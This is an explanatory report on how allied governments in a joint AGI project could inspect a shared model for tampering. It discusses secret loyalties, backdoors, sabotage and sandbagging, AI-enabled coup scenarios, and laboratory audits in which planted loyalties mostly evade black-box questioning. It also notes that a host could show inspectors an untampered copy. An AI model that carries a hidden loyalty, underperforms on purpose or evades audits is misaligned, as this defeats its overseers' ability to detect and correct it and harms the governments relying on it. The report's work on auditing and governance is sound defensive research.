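# Mutual inspection among allied governments as a check on tampering with shared AI models

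## What would tampering with a shared AI model consist of?

Under mutual inspection, governments that build an AI model together let one another examine how they made it, so that each can check that no partner has secretly altered it. It is part of plans for joint projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do. Several allied governments, the members, would pool money, chips and researchers, and all of them would use the shared model in their ministries, armies and intelligence services. No such project is publicly known to be running yet. In most of these plans, one member would host most of the staff and machines, or hold most of the votes. This leading government would have the best opportunity to turn the model to its own ends.

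Whether inspection could reassure the other allied governments depends on what inspectors would need to find. Tampering here means any change that one member makes to a shared model or its training without the others' knowledge and agreement.

### How developers make a model, and who would hold each stage

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights by training the model on data. They first collect trillions of words and word fragments from web pages, books and computer code, and filter out what they do not want. In the main training run, or pre-training, thousands of chips process this material for weeks or months. At each step, the program predicts the next fragment from the fragments before it, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct fragment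 would have received a higher probability. Formally, the run reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the fragment at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Developers log the loss and save copies of the weights throughout the run.

The pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. In post-training, developers give it one by training it further on a much smaller set of example answers, then rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Finally, operators deploy the model by installing the weights on servers, adding standing instructions and monitoring software, and connecting the model to documents and tools. Some also train their own copy further for their own work.

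In a joint project, members would have unequal control over these stages. Every member could contribute data, but much of the rest would come from the open internet, which no member controls. The main training run needs a huge amount of chips and electricity in one place, so it would probably happen on the leading government's territory. Post-training needs fewer machines and people, so a small team could keep control of it. Deployment is the only stage at which every member could have its own copy of the model, provided it received the weights and not just remote access.

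Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might compromise advanced models, regard pre-training and post-training as the main points of entry. Outsiders can tamper with pre-training by planting text on the public web. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get past the model's safeguards. Outsiders cannot be sure, however, that their text will survive the filters or have the intended effect. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so tampering there usually takes an insider, who can see the filters and target the model much more precisely. A member government with its own staff in the project has such insiders from the start.

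A member could still tamper with the model after training ends. Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes to finished weights leave fairly obvious traces, but they worry that someone could train an altered version elsewhere and swap it for the approved one. When the model is deployed, a member could also change its standing instructions or the software that monitors it.

### Secret loyalty and its neighbours

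Researchers worry most about tampering that gives a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a foreign state, a company executive or some other powerful actor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds the condition that someone must have intentionally made the model advance the principal's interests.

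The condition about intent can decide whether a model counts as having a secret loyalty. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended by-product of the model's knowledge of its own origin. This comes close to a secret loyalty, but if xAI's account is right, it does not qualify because nobody intended it. Allies would face the same difficulty with more at stake. If partners caught the shared model favouring a leading government, that government could claim it was an accident, and the partners could rarely disprove this from the model's answers alone. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the records of who did what during training.

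Some tampering is less extreme. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for an attack that only makes a model less capable, slower or less reliable. An open national bias is a slant that shows whenever the subject comes up, as when a model repeatedly praises the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions, although they may never agree on what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a set trigger is present, such as a particular phrase, so a test that doesn't include the trigger can miss it.

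A backdoor is harder to distinguish from a secret loyalty. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) distinguishes them by what the attacker specifies. In a backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas in a secret loyalty the attacker instils a general aim of advancing X's interests, and the model works out in each situation what would help X and whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. Such a model must in some form represent who X is and what X wants, which a backdoor does not require. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to how capable the model is. They argue that the attacker's technique may be identical, and that the same doctored data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a much stronger one to scheme. If they are right, partners should not accept an apparently trivial alteration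 just because it has little effect on the current model.

Favouring a country in conversation is also very different from working for it. Joe Kwon discusses an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026), who trained models to favour the United Kingdom using data from which they had removed every overt reference to the country. Such a model names the United Kingdom as its favourite country, but no one has shown that it plans covertly on Britain's behalf or tries to pass its preference on. Kwon calls the gap between this preference and such behaviour large, and leaves open whether similar methods could close it.

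### How widely the loyalty is active, and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth runs from loyalties that need a narrow trigger, such as a password, to loyalties that are always active, so that the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth runs from a single action that the attacker has chosen in advance to whatever the model itself judges most useful. With hypothetical examples from a shared government model, the four corners look like this:

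| | Action fixed in advance | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Active only on a set signal | The model adds one particular flaw to software that it writes for a partner's defence ministry | After a password, the model does whatever would best serve the leading government |
| Active all the time | The model shades every estimate of the leading government's strength upwards | The model looks for openings in every task, and holds back when discovery seems likely |

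The top left corner is a backdoor with a beneficiary. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) likewise places backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum, so there is no sharp boundary between them.

Their own experiment is a narrow case. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to encourage acts such as political violence or sabotage, but only when a user already held extreme views and the act would favour one specific politician. In new test conversations that met these conditions, the models did so about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, they did so at most 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants, and tests that used only their answers mostly missed the loyalty.

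So the narrow kind exists, at least in small models in a laboratory. It is less clear whether anyone could yet produce the kind in the bottom right corner. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods could produce the broader kinds. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but expected this might change in the near future. Such judgements date quickly, and a joint project that aims at AGI should probably plan for the broad kind anyway, because a system able to do nearly every human job could presumably also work as a spy.

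### Loyalty to a state, loyalty to a person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of why anyone would want such a model. It examines how a small group, or a single person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, and names three conditions that would make this easier. First, a leader whose AI workforce openly obeys only him no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse. Second, secret loyalties in AI systems would give him, or someone outside the chain of command, similar control without anyone noticing. Third, exclusive access to the best systems would leave everyone else outmatched.

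These conditions reinforce one another, most clearly when models inherit loyalties. The three authors concede that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would currently be very difficult, because the work would be long and technical. That protection weakens once AI does most AI research. The head of a project could replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors and pass the loyalty on, until a descendant was deployed in the armed forces. Davidson, writing later in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, says the potential for catastrophe begins when AI matches human experts at AI research.

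The coups report illustrates the sequence with a fictional Project Prometheus. In 2030 the US government gathers its AI research into one project under a Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his staff with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them embed a loyalty to himself in every new system. No outside organisation can detect it, since nobody else's AI is as good as the project's own. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders. The story isn't evidence, and each step assumes AI well beyond anything that existed when the report was written. It does illustrate the strongest part of the argument, which is that the tampering takes place among systems used only inside the project, perhaps long before any army considers buying an AI system.

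Joe Kwon finds the same mechanism partly reassuring. Today's model will be obsolete in a few years, so an attacker who wants power then needs the loyalty to survive each change of generation. It can pass to a successor only through a limited set of places: the successor's training data, decisions about its design, its weights, and the instructions and rewards that shape its conduct. Inspectors can watch those places even if they cannot foresee what a loyal model would do. But Kwon recognises that other AI models may do much of the watching, and that an earlier loyal generation may already have compromised them.

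Most of this work concerns danger within one country and needs some adaptation to apply to allies. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely culprits, while Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first. This disagreement matters much less in a joint government project, because the project's leaders answer to states, but it still matters a great deal whom the model is loyal to.

A state seeking an advantage over its allies would want the model to give their officials answers that err in its favour, such as intelligence estimates that flatter it or negotiating advice that concedes too much. Its own ministers and officials might well approve. A leader seeking power at home has to deceive his compatriots too, starting with the courts, the legislature and the officer corps, so some people inside the leading government might help allied inspectors. But inspectors may find this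 loyalty harder to recognise. A model loyal to a president behaves like one loyal to his country until the two interests conflict, for instance in a disputed election, and a test for national favouritism would probably not cover that situation.

Such a plot would also threaten allied countries. Forethought argues that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI could ultimately give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world. Its safeguards for any centralised project therefore include oversight by several government bodies and, ideally, by allied nations. Yet Forethought also advises against centralising AI development unless other risks require it. With only one project, outsiders would know too little to audit it, the project's own AI auditors might share the tampered model's loyalty, and no rival system of equal strength would exist to act as a check. Centralisation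 also has benefits, including less racing between projects and better security against theft. A joint project improves oversight by involving more governments, but if members give up their own advanced work to join, it has the same weaknesses as any other single project.

### Four cases

Suppose the members agree that in a military emergency the shared model will put the leading government's requests first, and they write this into the model specification, the document that sets out how they want the model to behave. This is not tampering, even if the partners come to regret it. Kwon and colleagues distinguish such overt loyalties from secret ones because public scrutiny and ordinary governance may be able to deal with overt ones. If the members classify the rule, however, every government knows of it but the civil servants who use the model do not. This would seem to count as a secret loyalty,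 with all the members party to it, because the definition mentions users as well as auditors.

If the leading government inserts the same rule on its own, after its partners have approved a specification without it, that is both tampering and a secret loyalty. The resulting model could still be identical, down to the last weight, to the one the partners openly agreed to, and the two cases would differ only in what the partners approved and how the rule was added.

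A national version of a shared model is usually harmless. A member trains its own copy of the approved weights further, so that its diplomats receive advice that puts their country first. The users know they have a national version, and the shared model is unchanged. The adapted copy becomes a problem if the member supplies it to a partner as the common version, or uses it to write code and training data for the next shared model. The second use could introduce a national loyalty into the next shared model even though nobody had altered the current one. Members would need to agree in advance which copies may be used to build a successor.

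The remaining case is a weakened version. The leading government keeps the full model and gives its allies one that is worse at, say, finding flaws in software. This is tampering only if the government hides the weakness from its allies, who could otherwise object to it as a restriction. Whether the model is also secretly loyal depends on how the weakness works. A model that performs equally badly for every user fits Banerjee and Aarne's category of sabotage, in which somebody benefits but the model is not loyal to anyone. A model that works fully for the leading government but underperforms for everyone else does have a principal. Forethought describes this behaviour as a way for a secretly loyal system to give its principal exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

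Sabotage looks harder to detect between allies than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. They consider it relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and standard capability tests. But monitoring detects a drop from a known level of performance, and an ally that has only ever had the weakened version doesn't know how well the original performed.

### Why inspectors need an agreed specification

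An inspector who examined only the model could not tell the agreed emergency rule from the covert one. She would also need a specification that every member had approved and a record that tied it to particular weights. The record could be a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Forethought recommends taking the fingerprint immediately after training and storing it in several safe places.

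The specification would be hard to write. A general demand for neutrality would not be enough because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, people hold incompatible views of what balance means. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, but the first rule leaves open whose law applies when several governments share a model.

Ambiguous clauses cause further trouble, and Forethought's report considers three ways a model could handle them. If the model follows the drafters' intentions, the drafters gain a power that other readers of the text cannot check. If it defers to a committee, the committee gains the same power. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. The report does not settle on one approach, and its firmest advice is to search for difficult cases on a very large scale before relying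 on any of them.

Each unclear clause in the specification also leaves a gap in the allies' inspection, because a leading government can defend behaviour that suits it as its honest reading of the clause. The specification would have to be most exact where the members' interests conflict, such as on whose orders the model follows when two governments want incompatible things from it.

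## What rights do plans for joint AI projects give their members?

The agreement that founds a joint project would determine who must approve such a specification and who may check the model against it. No government has signed one, so the proposed terms come from researchers and from one coalition of companies and universities, and most are rough outlines.

The fullest plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would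 stop training the most advanced models outside the project. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and is sure that many of its details are wrong, so a clause may be missing only because he has not written it yet.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a looser partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, comparable to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes a plan without the United States for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and hardware but not enough to keep up with the leaders on their own.

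A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, is harder to define. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five concepts and finds no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of such a body. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European institution with trustworthy AI as its core mission and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* uses the name for a merger of the leading AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Members would presumably want quite different rights in a research institute than in the only project at the frontier.

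Project Tapestry is the only plan to have reached the stage of training models. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in 2026 so that institutions in different countries could train a common model without handing over their data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists Monash University in Australia and BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian developer, among the partners, but no government has joined as a member in its own right.

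| Plan | Who may see data, code and weights | Who may train separately | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The organisation owns the models, and releasing weights takes a special majority. Members have no stated right to examine data or code | Members need the project's approval and oversight above a set size | No clause |
| US-led allied partnership | Members learn the timing, size and datasets of training runs. They use the model remotely or through licensed holders of the weights | Members may adapt the model, but the project gets the best chips first | Any ally, at any time |
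| Oxford blueprint | Members share research findings and jointly developed secrets. The founders decide how to release models | National companies do their own post-training | No terms |
| CERN for AI | No agreed terms | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |
| Project Tapestry | Partners exchange weights and keep sensitive data to themselves | Every partner may build and own a version of the base model | Every partner, by a promised "right to exit" |

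### The votes in MacAskill's draft

MacAskill took his model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that it preferred a joint system, largely for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic, and the rules kept its voting share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

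The allies still had a say, because fourteen important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members on top of the American vote. If the members failed to agree on a budget, contract or launch within sixty days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

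In the AGI draft, each country's votes depend instead on its equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 of the 100 points, and the other eight founders would hold 15 between them. Another 10 would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. The project would sell the last 23 in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would not get votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and major ones would need two thirds.

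How much weight the United States carries therefore depends on how many of the remaining points come with votes. If countries other than the founders hold V voting points, the American share is 52/(67 + V). It reaches exactly two thirds when V is 11. MacAskill does not do this sum, but it follows from his figures:

| Voting points outside the nine founders | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for a major decision |
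|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the founders vote) | 77.6% | None |
| 10 (the reserved points vote, but no other country has bought any) | 67.5% | None |
| 11 | 66.7% | None |
| 23 (countries buy everything on sale, and the reserved points do not vote) | 57.8% | 8 |
| 33 (every point votes) | 52.0% | 14.7 |

The draft does not specify which of these rows would apply. It ties votes to equity, which suggests that the 10 reserved points would carry votes. But it lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members. The answer also depends on how many points the companies buy. If they bought 12 of the 23 points on sale and the reserved points carried no votes, other countries could never hold more than 11 voting points, and the United States could make major decisions by itself indefinitely.

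The timing would also favour the United States. Because the project sells its equity in stages, the founders might be the only voters when it chose the company to build AGI and set the first limits on the model specification. Excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty are also major decisions, so a government with two thirds of the vote could keep new voters out and delete any protections its allies had negotiated.

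All this assumes that only vote share counts, as in the draft treaty. The body of the paper adds a second condition, that two thirds of the founders must agree to any major decision. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need five allies and any four could block it, regardless of who buys equity. The treaty text probably omits this condition by mistake, since MacAskill says he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. Without the condition, however, the allies could start out with less protection than Intelsat's members had in 1964, when the United States could never take an important decision alone.

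Small founders might also have no seat on the board of governors, which would include only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. Eight allies sharing 15 points would average just under 1.9 each, but if they divided the points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably have no seat.

Belfield thinks the US government is more likely to make decisions itself and notify or consult its allies than to hold formal votes. He thinks consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution each risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. US control is hard to reconcile with his argument that a joint project would be safer and harder to misuse partly because it includes several decision-makers. His answer is that the allies could withdraw if they disliked what was happening, so the US government would have to keep most of them more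 or less content. The threat of withdrawal would restrain the US government only in matters its allies knew about.

### Could a member order an inspection?

In MacAskill's draft, limits on the model specification are a major decision, and he suggests that they should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. None of the other plans has a rule this close to banning the kind of tampering that allies would fear most.

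However, the rule governs only a document, and a member could still train a model that departs from it. The draft's definition of a safe model would not necessarily exclude such a model. It requires that the project has tested the model extensively to reduce the risk of losing control of it, and that the model cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans. A model that slanted its advice in favour of the US government might meet both conditions.

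No clause in the draft lets a member examine the shared model, its data or its code to find out whether anyone has broken the rule. The draft provides only for oversight of the members. A country that wants to train its own large model must let the project verify that it isn't giving the model the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way.

Suppose the Netherlands suspected that the American contractor had put a hidden loyalty into the model, and asked the board for an inspection. The draft does not cover this case, so one can only infer the outcome from its voting rules. If inspection is an ordinary decision, the American majority settles it. The Dutch might argue that it is a major decision, because the list of those includes "enforcement" of the project's agreements. But major decisions need two thirds of the votes as well as the agreement of six founders. The United States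 always has at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block the inspection even if all eight allies voted for it.

A high voting threshold helps a minority block a decision, such as a change to the specification, but it doesn't help allies who suspect tampering and want to start an inspection. They would need a right that one member, or a few together, could exercise without winning a vote.

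The founders' condition does give them some indirect leverage. Deploying a model is a major decision, so if the condition applied, four allies could withhold their consent until inspectors had seen what they asked for. They could also withhold it earlier, when the project chose its contractor, until the contract gave their inspectors access. This earlier opportunity seems more valuable. The draft does not define deployment, and if the term excludes models that the project uses internally to write code and train successors, a veto on deployment could come too late. According to Forethought's earlier work on coups, the most dangerous tampering involves that internal use. Blocking deployment would also deprive the allies themselves of the model, which their ministries might be impatient to have.

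Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives allies few rights for a good reason. It aims to get most of the benefits of an international project while giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which makes American agreement more likely and keeps the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy. This is a fairly persuasive argument against vetoes, because every extra veto is another way to stall. It is a much weaker argument against a right of inspection, since an inspector who reads training records does not decide anything. Washington might still object on grounds of secrecy.

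Belfield comes closer to outside inspection elsewhere in the same paper, where he proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities. He suggests that it could oversee the allied partnership, mainly when the model is released, much as nuclear inspectors follow enriched uranium from the plant to the power station. At that stage, he mainly wants monitoring for the risk that a licensed holder of the weights might copy them or train dangerous abilities into the model. Such an agency could presumably look for a hidden loyalty as well, but its founders would have to give it that task and let it into the central project, where the US national security community would control physical and computer security.

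### What members would see

Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, and they could own and operate their own ground stations. A member could use its own station to tell whether the satellites were carrying its calls, but not who else might be listening. The AGI draft does not include the right to technical information. Members would get a share of the profits, influence over decisions and permission to buy advanced chips, in addition to the remote access to models that countries in good standing receive. The organisation would own the models, and releasing the weights would require a major decision. In the body of the paper, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, but holding a fragment it cannot read would not let a government examine the model.

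In its 2025 report on Intelsat, Forethought had suggested a more generous arrangement, with full technological access for a small group of founders and less for everyone else. It also noted that the original right was limited, because American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellites. Satellite communications were mainly commercial, and armies built separate systems for classified traffic. AGI would matter much more to armies, so a similar exception could cover most of what an allied inspector would want to see.

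Under Belfield's plan, a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run was due, how long it would last, how much computing power it would use and which datasets would go into it. This would make it harder to hide a training run. It would also give inspectors a list of what should be there, which is useful if they can compare it with the data itself, but Belfield does not give allies a right to make that comparison.

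Members would use the finished model in one of two ways. The project could keep the weights and let users in every member country send requests to the model, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. With remote access, an ally could study only the model's answers, whereas a licensed body with the weights on its own machines could also examine the model's internal workings. Belfield treats the choice mainly as a trade-off between security and speed of service.

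Abecassis and colleagues emphasize sharing knowledge among members more. They want research findings to circulate regularly and the agreement to cover jointly developed industrial secrets as well as patents, because leading AI companies protect their methods mostly by keeping them secret. They leave the founders to decide whether members would receive the model weights. The founders might license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Publishing the weights would let anyone examine them, including every member.

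In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign company supplying computing power could plant vulnerabilities or manipulate a model's behaviour, and they advise the partnership to rely on members' own machines as far as possible. They also want only a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. The host countries would then have much the same opportunities to tamper as a foreign supplier, but the blueprint has no rule for checking what they do.

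Tapestry, by contrast, divides training between a central team and its partners. The central team develops a base model and sends it to the partners, each of which trains its copy further on local data and returns the changes to the weights. The central team then combines these changes into a new base model and sends it out again. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, which covers a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026, the organisers want people to be able to review and audit each contribution, keep a history of versions, and undo a single partner's changes later. They borrowed the idea from open-source software, where maintainers approve changes before adding them to the program. Of the published plans, this comes closest to a routine check on what each member does to the shared model.

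However, it conflicts with the project's main promise that partners keep full control of sensitive data, which never leaves their machines. Reviewers therefore receive a change to the weights without the data that produced it. At the Paris meeting, Hector Liu, who works on the K2 family of open models, argued that developers must be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data in case a government later wants to audit a particular collection or remove its influence. In Tapestry, the behaviour could trace back to a dataset that the auditor isn't allowed to open. Partners are supposed to describe what they contribute, including its origin, ownership and permitted uses, but a partner that meant to deceive the others would be writing its own description.

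The planned privacy measures could make the conflict worse. The AI Alliance's technical website for the project lists a provisional work group that is to consider secure aggregation, which lets the centre calculate the sum of all partners' updates without seeing any one partner's. This would protect partners whose updates might otherwise leak their data. Used in full, it would also prevent the centre from reviewing or undoing an individual contribution, so the partners will probably have to give up either some privacy or some ability to review and undo contributions.

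The AI Alliance's invitation to the Paris meeting assured partners that their choices about values would never leak into the shared base. The basic design does not guarantee this once partners return weights trained on their own material. A guarantee would require either a strict separation between training that adds knowledge and training that instils values, or reviewers who could recognise a value from changes to the weights. The project is at an early stage, and its governance and certification groups are provisional. It plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at frontier scale no earlier than summer 2027, if it can secure the funding and hardware.

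### Training separately, and leaving

MacAskill's draft would limit the ability of a partner that cannot inspect the shared model to train its own for comparison. Any member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about fifty times what GPT-4 took by Belfield's figure, and the project could change that threshold. Approving an application isn't on the list of major decisions, so it would seem to need only the American majority. The rule also binds the United States, but the United States could approve its own application. A partner that got permission would have to show that its model could not do much to automate AI research, so the model would be weaker in the field where the partner most needed an independent check.

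Belfield would allow separate training. He expects the partnership to absorb other frontier projects gradually by getting the best chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, while everyone else trains smaller models or adapts the shared one. Once the project moved to the next generation of chips, its older ones could go to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. An ally could therefore train whatever it liked on chips a generation behind.

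In the Oxford blueprint, members share the expensive main training run, and their national companies specialise in post-training and applications. Tapestry goes further and gives every partner the right to create a version of the base model that it fully owns and controls. Both plans let a country give its own version the values it wants, but the national versions are not independent models, because each starts from the shared weights and would inherit anything someone had hidden in them.

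Partners might also not learn equally from one another. In Tapestry's first trial, reported on 1 September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. If governments had very unequal computing capacity, the strongest member could end up supplying most of what the others received, even under formally equal rules.

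MacAskill's draft has no clause on withdrawal. It is meant to be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat also began with interim agreements. Its members started renegotiating them in 1969, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a bargain over AI if it expects its lead to grow. Allies that accepted weak rights in the hope of better ones later might have to negotiate from a worse position, with a government that already had AGI.

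Belfield's plan would let allies withdraw at any time. They would also commit money in stages, deciding every one to two years whether to build a bigger cluster and train the next model, and could ask for more information before paying for each stage. The AI Alliance promises Tapestry's partners a right to exit, and Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, wants the technology to guarantee it so that no partner has to rely on a contract or goodwill. The first trial gave this approach some support, since local training continued from the latest available update when another site dropped out. A partner that left because it no longer trusted the base model would still need an older version it trusted or a new model to start from.

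## What can partners learn by examining the finished model?

A partner that doubts the shared model can examine it before considering leaving. How closely it can look depends on the access the project gives it. With remote access, its inspectors can only question the model and read its answers, which auditors call a black-box test. If the partner has the weights on its own machines, its inspectors can also study the calculations inside the model, which is called a white-box examination. If it also has earlier versions of the weights, they can look for changes between versions. Banerjee and Aarne count this kind of auditing among four main defences against tampering, and consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

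Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory contests in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, then count how often auditors who don't know what it is find it.

### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger held such a contest with their secretly loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and encouraged extremists to act when this would benefit a particular politician. They played the auditors themselves and questioned the models in five ways. They asked outright about hidden loyalties, wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, did the same with a private planning note, had the model complete raw text without the chat format, and let it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The last four methods move the model away from its usual way of answering, where its training to keep a secret is presumably strongest.

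For each method, the researchers wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, which gave 30 answers per model. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge, and the prompts at the higher levels named the principal or the activating situation. They also ran Petri 20 times for each model and level. Petri is an automated auditor that uses one AI model to hold long conversations with another and then scores the conversations.

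| What the auditors knew | Highest share of revealing answers for any model and method | Automated auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untouched models |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3. The situation that activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4. The principal, but not the situation | 17% | No clear difference |
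| 5. Both | Not a real audit, since little is left to discover | Some difference, with many false alarms |

Knowing the situation without the principal didn't help. Knowing the principal helped a little, and perhaps more than the table suggests, because 17 per cent is a share of answers, not of audits. When the researchers questioned the models directly, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed the loyalty in five of its 30 answers, and the smaller and larger models gave three such answers each. An inspector who knew the principal and asked each model thirty questions would therefore have had at least three revealing answers from each to work with.

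However, she might not have recognised it. Lamerton and Roger checked every suspicious answer against a definition of the loyalty they had planted, and a real inspector would have no such definition. They also tested three variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. At the fourth level, direct questioning got at most one revealing answer in 30 from any variant, and the other four methods got none.

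False alarms were a serious problem at the fifth level. The automated auditor got the three models to act loyally in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, but it also got loyal-looking answers from the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model in 70 per cent, because extreme prompts can make an ordinary model misbehave. To correct for this, the researchers used a matched control, repeating the same test with another name in place of the principal's. When they did this with the five questioning methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, it gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the true principal's name and 4 to 8 per cent for the names of four other politicians.

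These models are tiny by the standards of a joint AGI project, the study covered only one narrow kind of loyalty, and the samples were small. Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box methods, but they conclude that white-box auditing and screening the training data are both likely to be needed alongside questioning the model.

Questioning worked better in a larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what allies would fear. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

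Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 58 per cent with its best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to complete. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, but letting the model write the user's turns did so in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with milder training against confession. The model kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic. A tampered government model might likewise write users from a particular ministry.

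Most of these methods need more access than a chat window gives. A partner with remote access would have to negotiate the right to write the first words of the model's replies, remove the chat format and send thousands of requests. Even then, the leading government would run the servers, so it could see the inspectors' requests and answer them with an untampered version of the model.

Hidden weakness may be even harder to find by questioning a model. A leading government might, for example, give its allies a version that underperforms on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which auditors looked for such models. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the auditors were given two of them and three honest models, and classified only one of the five correctly.

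### Holding the weights

A partner with its own copy of the weights can use every questioning method privately and as often as it likes. It can also check the copy's digital fingerprint to confirm which model it is examining. For many purposes these may be the main benefits of having the weights, because the evidence for white-box tools is mixed.

The most encouraging case is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that had scored its answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams discovered this. Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. These tools break down a model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as criticism of governments. The game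 involved one model and four teams, so it shows that such discoveries are possible but gives little indication of how often to expect them.

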